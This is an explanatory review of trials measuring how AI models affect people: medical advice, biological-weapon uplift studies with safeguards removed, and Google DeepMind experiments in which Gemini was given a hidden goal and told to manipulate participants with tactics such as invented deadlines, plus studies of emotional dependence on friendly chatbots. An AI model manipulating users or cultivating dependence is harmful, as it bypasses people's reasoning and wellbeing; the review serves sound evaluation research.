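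Working with a user can raise a model's accuracy as well as lower it. *ChatBench* (2025) compares how models do on benchmark questions alone and with users. Users of GPT-4o scored lower than the model alone on 57% of questions and higher on 15%. With a much weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, they scored lower on 39% and higher on 44%. As in the experiments on human-AI pairs, people helped more when the model was weaker.

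### Whether newer models close the gap

The models in the Oxford study date from 2024, and current models are far more capable. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but did not know whether people using them would also do better. One of the researchers, a GP, later responded to the objection that the models were out of date. In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*, she writes that studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain.

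Some newer tests cannot settle this question because no patients take part. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes an experiment that gives the system prepared facts in 60 written cases. This shows how the system handles information it already has, a task the Oxford models did fairly well.

*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about the first loss. Between June 2025 and April 2026, the researchers randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users with symptoms of their own to one of five health agents based on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. One agent let the user lead the conversation, as most chatbots do. Two worked through standard medical-history questions, and two chose their own questions.

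Doctors judged whether the agent's top five suggestions included the clinician's diagnosis for 517 people who had reported one. All four agents that interviewed the user did significantly better than the one that did not. Accuracy was 78% with the standard questions and 72% with the agents' own questions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So agents can recover at least some of the information that went missing in the Oxford study without following a detailed script.

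Breda and colleagues had no group without AI, and they scored the agent's list rather than the user's conclusion. They could therefore have missed a loss like the second, larger one in the Oxford study. They also scored the list against diagnoses that patients reported, which are less certain than diagnoses doctors have agreed on.

Zhang and colleagues tested models from 2025 and found that novices did better on biology problems with them than with the internet alone, whereas access to AI had not helped participants in the Oxford study. As in the Oxford study, the models alone often did better than people using them. Zhang's participants had far more time and could consult several models, so the difference in results between the studies may not be due to better models. Neither study shows whether members of the public who use a current chatbot choose the right level of care more often than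 those who search the web.

### Nine challenges and their proposed remedies

Paskov and colleagues conducted their interviews in July and August 2025, with 16 people who had run human uplift studies or were running one. They sorted the difficulties these people described into nine challenges:

| Challenge | What goes wrong | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | The study covers only a few of the ways to do a task | Shared libraries of tasks; scores for separate steps |
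| Control condition | Ordinary tools contain AI, so "without AI" is hard to define | State which tool or way of working the AI replaces; agree on standard controls |
| Recruitment | The people of interest are unavailable or too expensive | Report how the participants differ from them |
| Skill with AI | Some people get much more out of the same model | Measure skill beforehand and balance the groups; offer training |
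| Fixed treatment | The model, its filters or its tools change during the study | Developers guarantee and label a fixed version |
| Interference | Control participants secretly use AI or learn from people who have it | Monitor use; separate the groups; lend out restricted laptops |
| Expectations | People know that they have AI, which may change how they work | Hide the groups from graders and analysts |
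| Documentation | Secrecy keeps important details out of reports | Contracts that protect the right to publish; secure ways to share details |
| Interpretation | Readers apply the result to later models and more skilled users | State which model, users and period the result covers |

They also suggest further statistical analysis after the trial, using AI to speed up the research, and making use of staged releases. A company that cannot give everybody a new product at once could compare users who have it with those still waiting, as long as something like server capacity, rather than the users' characteristics, determines who gets it first. This comparison comes too late to protect the first group, but it can still inform the decision whether to extend the release.

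Most of these challenges are familiar from trials in other fields. Paskov and colleagues regard only the changing treatment as new with language models, because a drug's composition does not change overnight. One interviewee noticed that the same model refused more requests after an update, and could no longer access the earlier version.

Some of the remedies change what the trial measures. For example, training participants evens out differences in skill, but it suits a release trial only if ordinary users will be trained too. Researchers also have to decide whether to treat the effects of participants' expectations as a distortion or as part of normal use. Someone who tries harder because they have an AI assistant would presumably do the same outside the trial, at least until the novelty wears off.

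One interviewee wanted studies to separate how well people use a model today from how well they might use it after a few years of practice. A trial before release can directly measure only current use. Reviewers worried about the effects of practice could include a group of unusually skilled users, though nobody knows how closely those people resemble the ordinary users of the future.

The list reflects the views of the people who agreed to be interviewed. Paskov and colleagues approached 53 people, of whom 16 took part, and only one of those worked for an AI company. The interviewees also proposed the remedies, and Paskov and colleagues did not test whether studies that adopt them give more accurate results.

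### When people refuse to work without AI

METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, found that a control group may become unwilling to take part. In its first trial, from February to June 2025, experienced open-source programmers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

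METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. By then many programmers used coding agents. METR (2026) reports that 30% to 50% of the developers held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two. Another completed none of the tasks that METR required to be done without AI.

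Random assignment cannot correct for this, because the selection happens before it. If developers withhold the tasks where AI would save the most time, the trial compares the two conditions only on tasks where AI helps less. In the raw results, tasks with AI took 18% less time among returning developers and 4% less among new ones, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers these figures a probable lower bound on the benefit, but only very weak evidence of its size. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to do tasks they disliked.

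Agents also made time hard to measure, because some developers worked on something else while an agent was running and could not easily say how long either task had taken.

METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, tasks that the researchers choose, and assigning each developer to work either with or without AI throughout. The last option would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but more of those who dislike working without AI would probably decline to take part. Medical trials do not yet have this problem, since most people can still look up a symptom without a chatbot. If that changes, evaluators may have to compare a new system with the previous one instead of with no AI. They would then learn whether the new system is an improvement, but not whether people would be better off without either.

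### Strict tests or rich description

Researchers disagree about what these trials are for. Kelly and colleagues want them to produce evidence that other researchers can combine and policymakers can rely on. Their 33 guidelines include preregistration, tracking whether participants actually use the AI, and sharing data. For new claims about the effects of AI, they recommend a significance threshold of 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. They argue that this is needed because the field is young, researchers can analyse their data in many ways, and early false results would set bad precedents. They also cite evidence that only about half of published claims in the social and behavioural sciences hold up when researchers repeat the study with new data.

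In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) reject formal hypothesis tests for uplift studies. In their pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, ten employees without laboratory experience attempted a three-day procedure. Five had ChatGPT and the internet, and five had only the internet. Three people with ChatGPT finished on the first attempt, compared with one without it. If ChatGPT had made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur about half the time.

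Romero-Severson and colleagues learned more by watching people use the AI. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT with voice and video kept telling volunteers to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. The version used in the pilot gave answers so long that reading them slowed people down. The researchers conclude that people's skills and motivation vary too much, and success is too hard to measure, for a single yes-or-no result to mean much. They propose recording the number and type of mistakes at each stage and treating observations of how people use the AI as a main result.

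They suggest making the AI group about as large as one divided by the probability that a person would give up after a failure. If a determined user has a 1% chance of giving up, the group needs at least 100 people. They connect this size with detecting successes that occur about 1% of the time. By the formula for small usability tests, 100 people would have a 63% chance of producing at least one such success. That may be enough to learn that success is possible, but not to compare how often it happens with and without AI.

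The two positions overlap. Kelly and colleagues also recommend interviews and screen recordings, and treat p-values as degrees of evidence rather than as a pass or fail. Romero-Severson and colleagues agree that larger studies are better. They differ mainly over how the result will be used. Romero-Severson and colleagues note that uplift studies do not currently decide whether a system may go ahead, so nobody needs a single unambiguous answer. If a company does use a trial to decide on a release, it needs to know how large the effect is and how uncertain the estimate is, and a trial with ten people is too small to show that. The Oxford researchers needed both approaches, because the comparison between groups showed that the chatbots did not help and the transcripts suggested why.

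A strict threshold reduces false positives, but it also makes real harms easier to miss. A trial with 373 people per group has an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 45% to 35% at the 0.05 threshold, but only about a 50% chance at 0.005. A company that treated "not significant at 0.005" as permission to release would be assuming its product was safe when the trial could easily have missed a harm. Kelly and colleagues allow looser thresholds for direct replications and for preregistered trials with more than 1,000 people per group, but a pre-release trial will rarely be either. A better rule for safety would be to act on the harmful end of the confidence interval, which is the plausible worst case.

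Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following their guidelines improves research, and that some teams will find the guidelines demanding. They hesitate to offer a reduced version because the guidelines depend on one another. A team that can recruit only ten participants should therefore watch them closely and report the result as a usability test, without claiming to have measured whether the system helps or harms.

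## Trials of whether a model helps people do dangerous tasks

Developers run human uplift studies to test whether a model helps people with dangerous tasks, such as planning a biological attack. A large benefit to participants is a bad result in these studies. The control group usually has only the internet, and graders who know the subject score what each group produces.

Developers need to compare how people perform with and without the model because its answers alone don't show how much risk it adds. Much dangerous-sounding information is already public. A model that recites a virology textbook may look alarming in a red-teaming exercise, but it adds little risk if the book is in every university library. A model that reveals nothing secret could still be dangerous if it helps someone connect public facts that they would not have connected alone.

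### From a trial to a capability threshold

Anthropic publishes a policy that ties the safeguards on its Claude models to what each model can do. The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety report that accompanies the model, describes two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. The second, CB-2, concerns new kinds of weapons that could cause far more damage than COVID-19. A model that reaches either threshold needs stronger protection, including filters that block dangerous exchanges as they happen and security against theft of the model.

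The participants usually work with a version of the model whose safeguards Anthropic has removed, so the trials show what an attacker could do after getting past the filters or stealing the model. Other tests are needed to determine whether the filters can be bypassed.

For some trials, Anthropic states what result it would consider notable. Its staff then weigh the trials together with red teaming and automated tests, so no single score decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic no longer requires proof to treat a model as having CB-1 capabilities. In June 2026, it treated Claude Mythos 5 as having them because it had no compelling evidence to the contrary. This precaution is sensible when the trials are small.

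The wording of CB-2 changed between April and June. In April, a model met it if it could "significantly help" capable attackers, and Anthropic conceded that many models already did so on a literal reading. By June, a model had to be able to replace the scarce experts whom attackers would otherwise have to recruit. This is harder to meet and requires a different trial. Researchers now have to test whether ordinary biologists with the model do as well as leading specialists, not just whether they do better than they would without it.

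### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research organization in Massachusetts, ran the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes how 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on five tasks. Together the tasks model making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. Participants received a goal for each task but no method, and had to choose the materials themselves. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

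The primary outcome was finishing the three core tasks. Four people with models did so (5.2%), as did five without (6.6%).

The model group did better on most other measures. Its success rate was higher on four of the five tasks. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the model group completed the step. The clearest difference was in keeping cells alive, where 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059). The difference was statistically significant among people who attended nearly every session, but that comparison leaves out those who gave up. The researchers afterwards added an analysis that pooled the tasks, which estimated that the success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times as high with models. The 95% range for that estimate is 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no effect.

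The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than expected. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish, and about 75 people per group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting that difference. With so few people finishing, groups of that size could reliably detect only a very large increase. By the sample-size formula for randomized trials, detecting a rise from 5% to 20% at the 0.05 threshold with 80% power requires 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.16) ÷ 0.0225, or about 73 people per group. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% requires 432 per group, so the trial would probably have missed the effect if models had doubled the number of novices who finished.

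The conclusion is the same at the harmful end of the confidence interval, where the completion rate would be 2.62 times as high with models. If the internet group's rate is taken as 6.6%, the rate with models would be about 17%.

The participants' records suggest that tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire only by doing something, is at best part of the explanation for the result, although many readers explained it that way. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines one task that began with a choice of materials, which a person could work out entirely at a computer. The trial recorded a correct choice for 56 of the 60 people in the model group who got that far, but many had requested several options, with the right ones among them. According to their notebooks, only 29 used both the right materials and a suitable method in their last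 attempt, and 12 of those 29 succeeded.

About half of the 60 had failed before their manual skill could matter, often after bad advice from the model. Of the rest, 41% succeeded, which is probably a higher rate than the others would have achieved, since people who choose well may also be better at lab work. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes they saw, and handle badly written questions better.

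### Novices at a computer

In a study by Scale AI, SecureBio and others, Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems that could be solved without a laboratory, with up to 13 hours for the longest set. The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high with models as without them, and accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%.

Novices with models beat experts without AI on three of the four sets the experts had attempted. On a test of practical virology questions, novices with models averaged 27.7%, experts 22.2% and novices without models 5.1%. The comparison with experts probably overstates the novices' advantage, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

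Models working alone did even better than novices with models on most of the question sets. On one set, the best model scored 60.5%, while novices with models scored 42.2%. The main exception was a set on which novices with models beat every model working alone, but a few participants had found questions from that set online, which may have helped them.

The result is less certain than its confidence interval suggests, because only ten people, none with a science background, supplied the answers for six of the eight sets, and they alternated between having models and not having them in a fixed rather than random order. On the one set where models made no clear difference, every participant had received the key scientific paper in advance, so much of the models' help on the other sets may have been finding the right source. However, mistakes in the instructions and refusals by models also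 affected the set where participants had the paper.

### Why both results can be right

A computer test ends with a correct answer, but laboratory work requires many further steps. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a project needs a sound plan and competent execution, and that one novice in ten can carry out a sound plan. If models raise the share of novices with a sound plan from 40% to 80%, the share who complete the project rises from 4% to 8%. By the same formula, researchers would need 20 people per group to detect the improvement in planning and about 550 per group to detect the improvement in completion. A model could therefore double the real risk while a computer study reports a large effect and a laboratory trial reports none.

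Mistakes are also more serious in a laboratory than on a test. When novices with models in the computer study said they were completely certain, they were right only about 45% of the time. In a laboratory, a confident mistake may waste a week, and the novice may not know which step went wrong.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two studies, also concludes that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. However, *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) warns that biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on attackers' lack of laboratory experience. The reanalysis of the Active Site records partly supports this warning, because some of what looked like poor laboratory skill was due to the model's bad advice, and newer models give better advice.

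### Developers' own trials

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists a published trial for only one of seven AI companies, Anthropic. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. They used either basic internet resources alone or those resources plus a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Zhang and colleagues report that trials of this kind found notable uplift and that this finding contributed to stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4.

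Anthropic's trials in 2026 used more highly trained participants:

| Model and date | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | PhD-level biologists writing a protocol: 12 with the model, 10 with an earlier model, 6 with the internet only | 4.3 critical failures on average with the model and 6.6 with the earlier one, out of a possible 18 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 10 PhD-level biologists planning a catastrophic scenario | No plan both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed |
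| Claude Mythos 5, June | 5 teams, each with a biologist, an operational expert and a skilled user of language models | No plan free of critical gaps |
| Claude Mythos 5, June | 7 PhD chemists with the model, 3 with the internet only | "Significant uplift", without published scores |

In the protocol trial, any one critical failure would have ruined the whole procedure. Participants using Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, well above the threshold Anthropic had set of fewer than 1.8, although they did significantly better than the internet group. In an earlier trial, participants using the previous model, Opus 4.5, averaged 5.6. The newer model may have been worse at the task, but participants in the earlier trial also had four days instead of three to complete their 16 hours of work, and with ten people in each group the difference could be due to chance.

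The two April trials also used different kinds of threshold. The first depended on the participants' average result, while a single credible plan would have met the second. The second kind seems better suited to misuse, where one success may be enough. An average of four failures could hide a participant who had none, although in this case the best protocol still had two.

The strongest evidence for CB-2 in June came from a harmless exercise on protecting a crop from disease. Six biologists, three specialists in plant disease and three generalists, each worked with an expert in language models. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams, and Anthropic took this to suggest that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But every team had the model, so the exercise did not measure the specialists' advantage without it. Graders estimated that the work would have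 taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 did not reach CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It added filters for advanced biology to the public version, Claude Fable 5, and offered vetted users access to the filtered capabilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version explains that Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. An outside review of that later version by MCNAIR found that most of the risk determination depended on the model's failures in exercises with people, such as poor strategic judgment. The determination therefore relies heavily on small trials.

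*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results for the November model, in which no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In one scenario 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in another. Such statements are weak evidence, because in the Active Site trial people without models became more convinced over the weeks that a model would have helped them, while people who had one became less convinced that it did. Mowshowitz agrees that the November model falls short of CB-2, but objects that Anthropic does not make clear what score would have crossed the threshold.

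### Who takes part, how well they use the model, and how long the result lasts

Critics can fairly object to testing novices in these trials. A novice needs a great deal of help to become dangerous, while a trained biologist may need help with only a few steps. Trained people can also recognize a wrong answer and ask a better question. In the June chemistry exercises, Anthropic found that the model gave more help to users with more expertise. On this view, a trial with undergraduates could show no effect long after a model had become useful to the trained people who pose the most concern.

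There are far more novices than experts, however, and CB-1 is explicitly about people with basic training. It is reasonable to match participants to the threshold, using students for CB-1 and experienced teams for CB-2. Expert testers also have gaps in their knowledge. Several of Anthropic's April red-teamers thought the model helped most where the user knew least, but one cautioned that people may not notice errors outside their own field.

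Participants may also get less out of a model than a determined attacker would. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image for the model to examine, and some people hardly used the models. In the computer study, models alone often beat novices who used them, which also suggests that the novices didn't get all they could from the models. More use would not necessarily have helped, since heavy users in the Active Site trial did no better at keeping cells alive, though heavy users are not necessarily skilled users. Active Site's researchers advise against treating their result as a worst case.

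To account for participants' lack of skill with a model, Anthropic puts a skilled user on the team or compares the participants' results with those of the model working alone. In the April protocol trial, the model working alone as an agent averaged 4.0 critical failures, and the biologists who used it averaged 4.3, so their lack of skill with the model probably did not hide much of its ability. A developer worried about misuse should give more weight to trials with skilled users.

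The hardest problem to solve is that results go out of date as models improve. The Active Site trial ended in August 2025 and its results appeared in February 2026. By November, Rodriguez and colleagues could show that newer models avoided some of the errors that had held participants back. A finding of little uplift therefore becomes outdated quickly, while a finding of substantial uplift probably remains valid, because later models are rarely less capable. Evaluators can keep a trial useful for longer by asking each new model the participants' recorded questions and checking whether it repeats the old mistakes. This would show whether the advice has improved, but not what a person would have done with better advice.

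### What developers should report

Readers can judge such trials only if developers describe them properly. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard that they developed with advice from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The first version covers chemical and biological benchmarks, with preliminary guidance on human uplift studies in an appendix. Its checklist has six headings, and most of the items apply to trials with little change:

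| Heading | What a report on an uplift trial would state |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | Which danger the task represents, and what result would rule the capability in or out |
| Test construction and grading | How the graders worked and how often they agreed |
| Model elicitation | The exact version, which safeguards were active, and how participants could use it |
| Model performance | Averages, best results and margins of error |
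| Baseline performance | Who the comparison group were, how the researchers recruited them and how they did |
| Interpretation | How the evidence supports the conclusion, what would overturn it, and whether reviewers disagreed |

Anthropic's April protocol trial does fairly well by this list because its write-up includes group sizes, a description of the model version and a threshold for notable performance. The June chemistry trial does worse because readers learn that seven chemists outperformed three, but not by how much. Mowshowitz's complaint about the November card concerns the first item on the list.

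Some details could help an attacker, so McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave them out of the public report and give them to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute. The developer would then publish a statement from that body. They also ask developers to say how long reviewers had to interpret the results before release, since a trial that ends the day before launch is very unlikely to have influenced the decision.

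STREAM assesses how a trial is reported, not the trial's quality. A developer could follow every item and still have tested only ten people with no control group, but readers would know that when deciding how much to trust the conclusion.

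## Testing for manipulation and emotional dependence

Human uplift studies measure what users might do to other people with a model's help. A model can also harm the person using it, by steering them into a bad decision or by becoming hard to stop using. As with other interaction harms, evaluators cannot tell from a transcript alone whether this has happened, because the harm is a change in the person's beliefs, choices or attachments.

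Researchers question people before and after they use the system, give them chances to act, and compare groups that used different versions of it or did not use it.

### Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) describes nine experiments at Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The experiments tested Gemini 3 Pro, a model from November 2025, on public policy, finance and health in each country. The paper defines manipulation as persuasion that gets around a person's ability to reason, such as by exaggerating a danger or inventing a deadline. Under this definition, persuading people with honest evidence is not manipulation, even if it changes just as many minds.

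Each experiment had the same steps:

1. Participants read about a choice and mark their position on a scale from 0 to 100. The policy questions include whether India should replace farm subsidies with a yearly cash payment. In finance, participants divide imaginary money between a safe fund and a risky one. In health, they compare two invented supplements, one stronger and one with fewer side effects.
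2. Researchers randomly assign about a third of them to read cards that favour one side. The others chat with the model for at least five turns, and the model has a hidden goal of winning them over to one side. For half of these people, its instructions also tell it to use particular manipulative tactics. For the other half, they tell it not to deceive anyone or invent facts.
3. Participants mark their position again.
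4. They get two chances to act on it. One is a commitment in principle, such as signing a petition or asking to speak to an adviser. The other costs money: they can donate part of their bonus, invest an extra one or exchange some of it for a trial of the supplement.
5. They answer questions about the model, and the researchers explain what was really going on.

People who initially disagreed with the model or the cards counted as changed if they crossed the midpoint of the scale. Those who were neutral or already agreed counted as changed if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. Under the first rule, a move from 49 to 51 counted as much as one from 5 to 95.

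The published counts give these percentages:

| Outcome | Cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: strengthened view | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: agreed to sign petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: strengthened view | 17% | 42% | 49% |
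| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance: invested bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: strengthened view | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The model had its largest effects in finance, where the odds of changing sides were 3.44 times as high with the manipulative version as with the cards (confidence interval 2.63 to 4.51). The odds ratio was 2.10 for policy and 1.42 for health. The model changed behaviour less than belief, and the difference in policy donations could be due to chance, as could all the differences in behaviour in the health experiments.

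Part of the gap between topics comes from the cards. The health cards looked like reviews from a focus group and strengthened 58% of preferences, while the finance cards looked like analysts' opinions and strengthened only 17%. The same model would look weaker next to more persuasive cards. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health, which Akbulut and colleagues suggest may be a side effect of its safeguards.

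Results in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. These comparisons pooled people who had used the model with people who had read the cards, so they don't show how much the model's own influence varied. They do show that the populations responded differently to the tasks, which is a good reason to test in several countries.

### Frequent manipulation and successful manipulation

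Akbulut and colleagues also used a language model to look for eight manipulative tactics in the policy conversations. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the other version, but the two versions did not differ significantly on any of the four policy outcomes. An evaluator who only counted tactics would have judged the first version over three times as bad, although people responded to both in much the same way.

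Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, while disparaging a group of people and casting doubt on other sources of information were associated with more. No tactic was significantly associated with behaviour. These are correlations, and the model may have used fear mainly with people who were already resisting, which would make fear look less effective than it is.

Counting manipulative tactics is useful because an attempt to bypass someone's reasoning is objectionable even when it fails. Measuring outcomes doesn't separate manipulation from legitimate persuasion, because it counts everyone whose mind changed, including people who heard a good argument. A release review needs both figures and should not use one to estimate the other.

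### How the results enter Google's release assessments

In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. The policy sets "critical capability levels", at which a model without extra safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. For manipulation, the concern is that someone could misuse a model to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. A company representative quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) said that the new tests included human participants.

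The results first appeared in a release assessment two months later. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) states that the model was more effective at manipulation than the comparison without generative AI, but not significantly more than earlier models, and stayed below the alert threshold. Google sets alert thresholds below the critical level to allow time to respond. It concluded that the model had not reached the critical level for manipulation or any other risk and was acceptable to release.

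Comparing a model only with its predecessor would be risky, because several small increases could add up without any one being significant. The comparison with cards helps guard against this, as long as the cards stay the same. Google calls the manipulation level exploratory and says it may change.

The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* requires an assessment before a new frontier model's first external release, except for some low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. Later versions of the model need a new assessment only if their capabilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier conclusion. If a model reaches an alert threshold, Google analyses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response, usually more safeguards.

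The framework treats manipulation as misuse, so this threshold does not cover a model that makes people dependent without anyone intending it to. To test for that, developers need different studies that last longer than one conversation.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. Participants used ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to nine groups, which combined one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) with one of three instructions (discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked).

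Questionnaires measured loneliness (scored from 1 to 4), contact with other people (0 to 5), emotional dependence on the chatbot (1 to 5) and problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use that causes trouble elsewhere in life. The dependence questions covered distress at separation from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it.

Among people who used the chatbot for the same length of time, those with the engaging voice scored 0.11 points lower on dependence than those with text, and those with the neutral voice scored 0.07 points lower. Personal conversations were associated with more loneliness (0.03 points) and less dependence (0.06 points) than open-ended ones. All these effects are small, and the advantages of voice faded among heavier users.

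Holding the length of use constant makes these results harder to apply to a release. People spent an average of 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice, compared with 4.4 minutes with text. If a voice makes people dependent by keeping them talking, comparing people with equal use leaves out part of the harm the evaluator is looking for. A developer choosing between voices should also compare the groups without this adjustment.

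Heavier users ended the study lonelier and more dependent, with less contact with other people, even after the researchers accounted for their earlier scores. But the researchers didn't assign them to heavy use, so something else, such as a break-up during the second week, could have caused both the loneliness and the long conversations.

Loneliness fell slightly overall, but because the trial had no group without AI, the season or a holiday might explain that. The researchers first measured dependence after a week of use, so they could not see any that developed in the first few days.

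Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 (39%) completed the study. The study excluded anyone who skipped the daily task three days in a row or averaged fewer than ten messages per session. The results therefore provide little evidence about people who lost interest, and may also miss some who left because the conversations upset them.

A small group of users can have serious problems that don't show up in averages. OpenAI's companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), reports that dependence rose significantly among the heaviest users in the trial. The most common condition in the top tenth was the engaging voice with no set topic. Most of about 6,000 frequent users of the public service showed almost no signs of emotional use, but a few showed them in more than half of their conversations. A release review should therefore examine the heaviest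 users separately.

### Friendly and distant versions of one model

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) varied how friendly a model was and measured the effect of each level on people. It used a steering vector, a pattern added to the model's internal activity at an adjustable strength. At a strength of +1, Llama 3.1 70B joked, claimed to have feelings and showed a personal interest in the user, while at −1 it was cold and formal. Users could not easily override this setting by asking the model to behave differently, as they could if the friendliness had been set by written instructions.

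The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of five strengths, to emotional or political topics, and to a version with or without memory of earlier conversations. Participants talked to their assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Dropout was much lower than in the ChatGPT trial. Of the 1,996 participants who had at least one conversation, 1,820 (91%) reached the end, and dropout did not differ between groups. The researchers paid £12 an hour plus bonuses for completed weeks.

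After a week of conversations, people who talked to a friendly version felt more understood than those who talked to a distant one, by 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100. They were also sadder that the conversations had ended and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, each by 6 points on the same kind of scale. Attachment was highest at +0.5, because people found the friendliest version off-putting.

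The friendly versions did not improve people's emotional health. The estimated difference was zero, with a confidence interval of ±0.05 standard deviations, which rules out all but a small average effect. People who discussed emotional topics ended up slightly worse off than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

Kirk and colleagues also looked for individuals who liked the model less over time but became sadder to part from it. They found this pattern in 23% of participants, and estimated that friendly versions produced one additional case for every 23 people, or one for every 11 when combined with emotional topics. These are early signs at most, because the classification counted any rise or fall in a person's scores, however slight.

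To avoid relying only on questionnaires, the researchers told participants at the end that the servers would shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye. Doing so took extra time for no extra pay, yet 44% said goodbye. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as in a separate study of 1,506 people who had talked to the model only once. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies, so the comparison is only suggestive.

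Researchers also need to measure how attachment forms. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) describes a cycle in which affirming, apparently non-judgmental replies encourage people to disclose more, which deepens the relationship and their reliance on it. Asking users about disclosure might therefore reveal a developing attachment before they notice it.

### Whether these studies overstate or understate effects

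A single-session test can overstate how much people like a friendly model and miss their growing attachment to it. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people at first rated friendly versions 11 points more engaging than distant ones, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points and their sadness at parting had grown. A/B tests that compare first impressions have the same problem, as do training methods that reward the reply people immediately prefer.

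The manipulation experiments probably overstate how easily a model could change important decisions. Participants had little reason to care about invented funds or supplements. They had to keep talking for five turns, and at least in the policy experiments they could not leave the browser window to check a claim. Changing their minds cost them a few pounds at most, and the researchers measured the change straight away, before it could fade. But a real manipulator could return every day and use what it had learned about the person. King (2026) cautions in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that behaviour in these studies does not necessarily predict behaviour outside them.

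The dependence studies seem more likely to understate the worst effects. The ChatGPT trial lasted four weeks, which is short for a relationship, and participants averaged only 5.3 minutes of use a day. Even the heaviest user averaged only 28 minutes. The researchers also chose the chatbot and often the topic, and someone who seeks out a companion chatbot at night after a bereavement may respond quite differently.

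Groups of about 109 people, the average size in the ChatGPT trial, are also too small to reveal much about rare cases of severe dependence. The study itself can cause distress. Kirk and colleagues found that sadness at parting rose mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access to the model. Ordinary users rarely face a fixed end date, although some lose a companion when a company changes or closes its product.

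### Turning a finding into an automated test

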